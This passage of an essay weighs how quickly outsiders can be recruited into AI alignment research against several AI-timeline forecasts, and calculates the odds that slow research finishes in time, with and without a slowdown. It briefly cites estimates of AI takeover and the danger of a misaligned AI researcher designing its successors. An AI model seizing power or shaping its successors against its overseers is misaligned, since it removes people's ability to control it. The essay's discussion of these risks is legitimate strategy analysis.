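Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, recruits more narrowly. It has held conferences in 2024, 2025 and 2026, each planned for more than 100 people, and participants proposed and led many of the sessions. Iliad described the goal of the first as "finding the True Names of AI alignment", meaning exact mathematical definitions of concepts that researchers now use loosely. The speakers included the physicist James Crutchfield and the mathematician Daniel Murfet, alongside alignment theorists such as Wentworth. Iliad published proceedings of the 2025 meeting, but we can't tell from attendance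 or proceedings how many visitors stayed in the field.

Iliad also teaches a four-week introduction to alignment. The course has 20 daily modules, with more mathematics and less coding than similar courses. It selects people by estimated mathematical strength, whereas mathematics counts for little on MATS's empirical track. In 2026 Iliad added three fellowship cohorts of 11 to 14 weeks, citing short timelines. A mathematician could take the course and then a three-month fellowship, and be doing alignment research within four months.

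### Proving oneself on narrower work

The people most likely to bring a new framework may never get the chance to look for one. Funders can judge a proposal to work on a well-defined technical problem, but they lack a basis for judging an unfamiliar theory of minds from someone they don't know. So an outsider may first have to spend years on conventional work, which is the deterrent Benson-Tilsen's reader had in mind.

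Researchers without personal ties to people in AI safety have a harder time moving into the field. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Alex Altair, who had recently chosen researchers for his team at Dovetail, says it is much easier to take on someone he already knows, because he has to vet strangers. To join the Alignment Forum, where much of the field's discussion takes place, even professional alignment researchers must first earn "significant trust", usually by posting good work on a related site.

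The distrust is mutual. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inside of neural networks at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to convert them to a religion. Money may not overcome this suspicion. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which scientists avoided large changes of subject even when substantial grants were available for switching.

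A period of narrow work teaches newcomers what others have tried, and the papers with large pivots seem to have suffered from a lack of that grounding. It also shows the field whether a famous physicist has understood the problem or is just confident. But if an outsider needs one year to learn the subject and two more to earn trust, the time saved in the invented 25-year example falls from four years to two. She will also have spent those two years absorbing the field's assumptions from the people whose approval she needs, and may have lost the outside perspective that made her worth recruiting.

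A trusted collaborator could shorten this stage, as a recommender from the new subject seems to do for doctoral applicants. PIBBSS's mentors already serve as such collaborators, and UK AISI offers its grantees an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with. A tenured professor can also skip the stage, because she doesn't need the field's permission or money to work on a basic question. But she still needs people in the field to read her work, and they have little time for people they don't know.

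## The years needed compared with the years left

A physicist who needs three years to learn alignment and earn the field's trust can help only if transformative AI takes longer than that to arrive. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive, partly because they are predicting different events.

### Forecasts and what they predict

Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his January 2026 forecast for when AI will be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's essay divides the forecast by US presidential term, with a 28% chance in the present term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. The most likely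 year was 2028 and the median was 2030, but Kokotajlo also gave a 10% chance that such AI was more than 25 years away.

Ord's own median forecast for transformative AI, as he defines it, is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away. He puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives later dates for a more demanding event. Its panel predicted when most panellists would agree that a commercial AI system could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens by then, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction,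 said 2047. Once the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century is included, the experts' forecast reaches even odds in about 2057.

These forecasts all came before METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that this alarmed people because a better model speeds up work on its successor, so there is less and less time to check each new model before it starts helping to build the next one.

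Kokotajlo and his colleagues responded within days. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This means, roughly, that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

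Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, is nearly as worried. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, again if nobody slows down.

| Forecast | Date made | Event | Chance or median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
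| Ord | Early 2026 | AI could take over if misaligned, and doubles the rate of progress | Median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AI beats strong professionals in all mainly non-physical work, at limited cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
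| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | About 33% within a year |

The five answers in the last column are to different questions. An AI that outperformed every professional but cost ten times their wage would not meet the panel's definition, yet it might be capable of taking over. Christiano puts the chance of an actual AI takeover next year at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026), well below the one-in-three chance he gives that AI will be capable of one.

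A reader of Ord's essay complained that his threshold was too vague for anyone to tell when AI had crossed it. Ord replied that he wanted to know when people need to have solved alignment or paused AI. If he forecast a sharper milestone, such as AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, he would also have to forecast how its date relates to that deadline. He is right that his threshold is more useful for planning, but it makes his forecast harder to check later.

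The deadline for alignment could also come before any of these events. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to design its successors would be extremely dangerous. If so, people need to solve alignment by the time such a system exists, even if it can't yet do most other jobs.

### How much weight the forecasts deserve

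Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who allowed six to eighteen months for what those leaders expected in six would have done well.

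The institute's panel made the same kind of error. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel could still be right about 2050, but its long-range dates deserve less weight than if its short-range ones had held up.

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought forward the group's medians for expert-level AI by about a year and a half. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher then fell from around 2030 to 2027 in less than three months. A student who chose a five-year doctorate based on the 2030 forecast would have lost more than half of the time they expected to have before such an AI arrived, all within their first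 term.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, and most gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's estimate. One method extrapolates AI's research taste, the ability that is hardest to teach in short training programmes. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's August forecast, mentions preliminary results in which Opus 5 matched expert humans on a test of research taste. The test used questions with checkable answers, so it shows little about whether AI can choose a good line of inquiry into what values are.

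Sceptics have newer evidence too. Naam points out that the length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even most people who worry about AI takeover think extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. Mowshowitz himself gives slightly less than even odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

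How likely AI is to arrive late depends partly on whether money or computing power will run short. Christiano sees no evidence that progress will slow by itself in the next four years. He thinks another ten years of progress is reasonably likely, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Demski, by contrast, expected the yearly chance of superintelligence to fall sharply after about 2030.

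Kokotajlo now says his January forecast is too late, and Ord's is probably somewhat late as well. But Ord's main argument still holds. He argued that people should spread their estimates widely because informed forecasters disagree so much, and they disagree at least as much now as when he wrote.

### The lead time with and without compression

Nobody has data on how many years alignment needs, so that number is even less certain than the forecasts. Every figure in the next table is an assumption. The first column repeats the invented 25-year example, and the second combines all the proposed forms of compression.

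| Stage | Years without compression | Years with compression | What the shorter figure assumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the framework | 10 | 10 | No dependable saving |
| Texts and teachers | 4 | 2 | Newcomers teach one another before textbooks exist |
| Training | 5 | 1 | A year-long fellowship, or recruits who already know how to do research |
| Usable results | 6 | 3 | Twice as many researchers on work that divides easily |
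| Total | 25 | 16 | |

Even under these generous assumptions, the compressed plan takes 16 years, including ten to find the framework. Long grants let people keep searching, and recruitment brings in more searchers, so either could lead to an earlier discovery. But nobody can say in advance how many years earlier, or how many years help from AI would save.

The length of the search therefore affects the total most. If work began in January 2027, the uncompressed plan would finish in January 2052 and the compressed one in January 2043. If the search took only four years, the compressed plan would finish in January 2037. If someone has already found the right framework but the field hasn't recognised it, the compressed plan would finish in January 2033. January 2029 is two years away, which is enough time for trained researchers to get results from concepts they already have, but not for a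 new framework.

### The chance of finishing in time

A project finishes in time if transformative AI arrives after it does. If *F*(*t*) is the chance that AI arrives by date *t*, the chance that a project due at *t* is in time is

*P*(*t*) = 1 − *F*(*t*).

In Kokotajlo's January forecast, AI had a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029, so work due then had a 72% chance of being in time. That chance fell to 37% for work due in January 2033 and 24% for work due in January 2037.

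The other forecasters gave fewer points, so the figures for the years between those points are estimates. Some of Kokotajlo's later figures are estimates too.

| Result ready by January | Kokotajlo, January 2026 | Ord | Forecasting Research Institute's experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2029 | 72% | about 90% | over 80% |
| 2033 | 37% | about 70% | over 80% |
| 2037 | 24% | about 54% | over 80% |
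| 2043 | about 17% | about 45% | about 73% |
| 2052 | about 10% | about 40% | about 57% |

On the panel's forecast, even the uncompressed plan is more likely than not to finish in time. This is the most favourable result for slow research, but it depends on using the milestone that would probably come last and on a survey whose short-range forecasts underestimated the pace of progress.

Compression saves nine years, moving the finish from 2052 to 2043, but raises the chance of being in time only from about 10% to 17% on Kokotajlo's forecast and from about 40% to 45% on Ord's. If the framework already existed, the same measures would cut the wait from 15 years to 6, raising the chance from about 18% to 37% on Kokotajlo's forecast and from about 46% to 70% on Ord's. Both men put much more probability on each of the next few years than on each year in the 2040s, so saving a year raises the chance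 more when the finish is already close. Fast training programmes therefore help most if the search is nearly over, which their organisers can't control.

The November forecast lowers all of these chances. If AI has a 35–65% chance of automating white-collar work before 2028, then work due in January 2028 has only a 35–65% chance of being in time, and work due a year later has less. Lifland and colleagues' headline numbers don't extend to the 2030s. As an illustration, if the chance of such automation by January 2029 is now 60%, and the remaining 40% is spread over later years in the same proportions as before, then work due in 2029, 2033 and 2037 would have a 40%, 21% and 13% chance of being in time.

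### Urgent projects and slow ones

A project can be worth something even if it has a low chance of being in time. Ord once thought there was too little time to write another book. He then estimated that a book takes about five years to have an effect and put the chance of transformative AI within that time at one in five, so the book would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He thinks people working on AI risk probably underrate anything that takes five years or more, including founding a field, doing basic research, completing a doctorate and training promising students.

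Ord's reason is that slow projects can compound. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after they account for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. But he chose an example he knew had succeeded, and many organisations founded in 2009 had no such effect.

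One can write the expected value of a project as

*V* = *P* × *L* × *E*,

where *P* is the chance that it is in time, *L* is its leverage, meaning how much difference a given amount of good work makes in the situations where it arrives in time, and *E* is the size of its effect. At equal leverage on Kokotajlo's January forecast, a result due in 2033 must have about 1.9 times the effect of one due in 2029 to be worth as much (72 ÷ 37). A result due in 2037 must have 3 times the effect (72 ÷ 24), and one due in 2043 about 4 times. On Ord's forecast, the multiples are about 1.3, 1.7 and 2.

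The November forecast hardly changes these ratios. In the illustration above, the chances for 2029, 2033 and 2037 all fell by the same proportion, so a 2033 result still needs about 1.9 times the effect of a 2029 one. The forecast greatly changes the comparison with work that produces results in the next few months, because that work might be ready before a 2027 arrival, while the later results cannot be.

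The leading reply to Ord accepts that people should spread their estimates widely but argues that most of them should still focus on short timelines. It gives a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. It argues that early arrival offers more leverage because fewer people are prepared for it, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that looks like the present one. It also argues that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early.

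Leverage can change the calculation considerably. Suppose work counts double if AI arrives between January 2029 and January 2033. On Kokotajlo's January forecast, a 2029 result would have a weighted value of 2 × 35 + 37 = 107, against 37 for a 2033 result. The slower project would then need about 2.9 times the effect of the faster one to match it, instead of 1.9 times.

The claim about usefulness matters even more. Suppose the 2029 result is so closely fitted to today's language models that it is useless by 2033. It would then help only if AI arrived between those dates, which has a 35% chance on Kokotajlo's forecast. The 2033 result would still help if AI arrived after 2033, which has a 37% chance, so the slower project could be the better choice even with a slightly smaller effect. On Ord's forecast, less than a third of the effect would be enough, because he puts only about 20% on AI arriving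 in those four years and 70% on it arriving later.

Neither man has measured how well such work lasts. Ord expects large changes by 2035 and points out that nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. Language models soon overtook the 2019 debate over whether AI could learn human values, which supports his view that work tied to one technology can become outdated quickly. But slow work can disappoint too, as MIRI's foundational mathematics did, so being slow doesn't make a project durable.

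Christiano does both kinds of work. He expects dangerous AI very soon, yet his main job is running a centre that is developing a theoretical backup plan for alignment in case today's methods fail completely. The source is Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a published version of his lectures introduced by the podcast host Rob Wiblin. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence. If he is right, a backup plan could have several times the effect of another improvement to current methods, and a slow project needs that larger effect.

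In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen argues that funders can neglect slow projects even if everyone correctly agrees on which projects are most urgent. If each funder pays for the top few without checking what the others are doing, the urgent projects get too much money and a project that would help in thirty years gets none. People then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding, and funders see few good ones and conclude that they aren't missing much.

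In an invented example, five funders can each make one grant. The first grant for urgent work is worth 10 and the first for slow work is worth 3, and each further grant of either kind is worth half as much as the one before. If all five funders back urgent work, the total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625, or about 19.4. If two of them switch to slow work, the total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 3 + 1.5 = 22. That is about 13.5% better, even though the first slow grant is worth less than a third of the first urgent one. The gain comes entirely from the falling value of extra urgent grants. If every urgent grant were worth 10, all five funders would be right to back urgent work.

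Nobody seems to know how far real funders make this mistake. Ord says the full range of funded work is hard to see, and he isn't sure whether the field has gone from hedging against early AI to betting on it. A donor paid for AFFINE's one-month seminar while its eleven-month fellowship had still not started. That fits Benson-Tilsen's description, but it is one case, and UK AISI's grants to economists and physicists are a case against it.

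Mowshowitz asks for plans that would work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. A single project can rarely suit both cases, but a field can if some people work on security and testing for next year while others search for concepts that may take a decade to find.

### What a slowdown would change

Most of these calculations would change if governments or companies slowed AI down. In August, the AI Futures Project, which had been unclear about whether it was allowing for government action, decided to forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Christiano's one-in-three estimate has the same condition.

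Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* reports that Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, expects AI as good as the best human experts in almost every field by about the end of 2027, and that he wants companies to slow their research to about a quarter of its current pace. If they did so now, the remaining 13 months would stretch to 52, and the date would move to spring 2031. That would give researchers a little over three extra years, which is enough to train a group of newcomers but too short for even the six-year plan in which the framework already exists.

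A slowdown has a larger effect for someone less certain that AI is imminent. If AI progressed at a quarter of its present pace, a 16-year project would face the same odds as a four-year project now. On Kokotajlo's January forecast, its chance of finishing in time would rise from about 17% to roughly 50%. The 25-year plan's chance would rise from about 10% to 36%, whereas all the forms of compression together raised it only to 17%. On these assumptions, a lasting slowdown helps slow research far more than training researchers faster does.

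This calculation optimistically assumes that AI progress slows in proportion to research, although companies might keep adding computing power. It also assumes that the slower pace lasts for the whole project, which would require competing companies and countries to hold back for 16 or 25 years. Alignment research might also slow somewhat, since its researchers would have weaker AI systems to help them and to study.

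Current proposals for a slowdown have more immediate aims. Christiano wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, because otherwise they could not safely slow down later. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published a second essay on pacing AI development, with a five-part plan for legislation. A pause that ended once companies had improved their security might last a year or two, which would help urgent projects more than slow ones.

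Even a modest chance of a long slowdown makes slow research more likely to finish in time. If there is a one-in-five chance that the quarter-speed pace comes into force and lasts, the 16-year project's chance of finishing in time is 0.8 × 17% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 24%. The slowdown accounts for 10 of those 24 points, and for nearly half of the 25-year plan's 15% chance. Someone who funds research on that scale is therefore relying heavily on a slowdown and has good reason to help bring one about. A commenter on Ord's essay goes further and argues that the field already puts too much effort into solving alignment and too little into lengthening timelines. But the 16-year project has to start now to finish in 2043. Waiting until 2031 to see whether a slowdown would hold would delay the finish to 2047.
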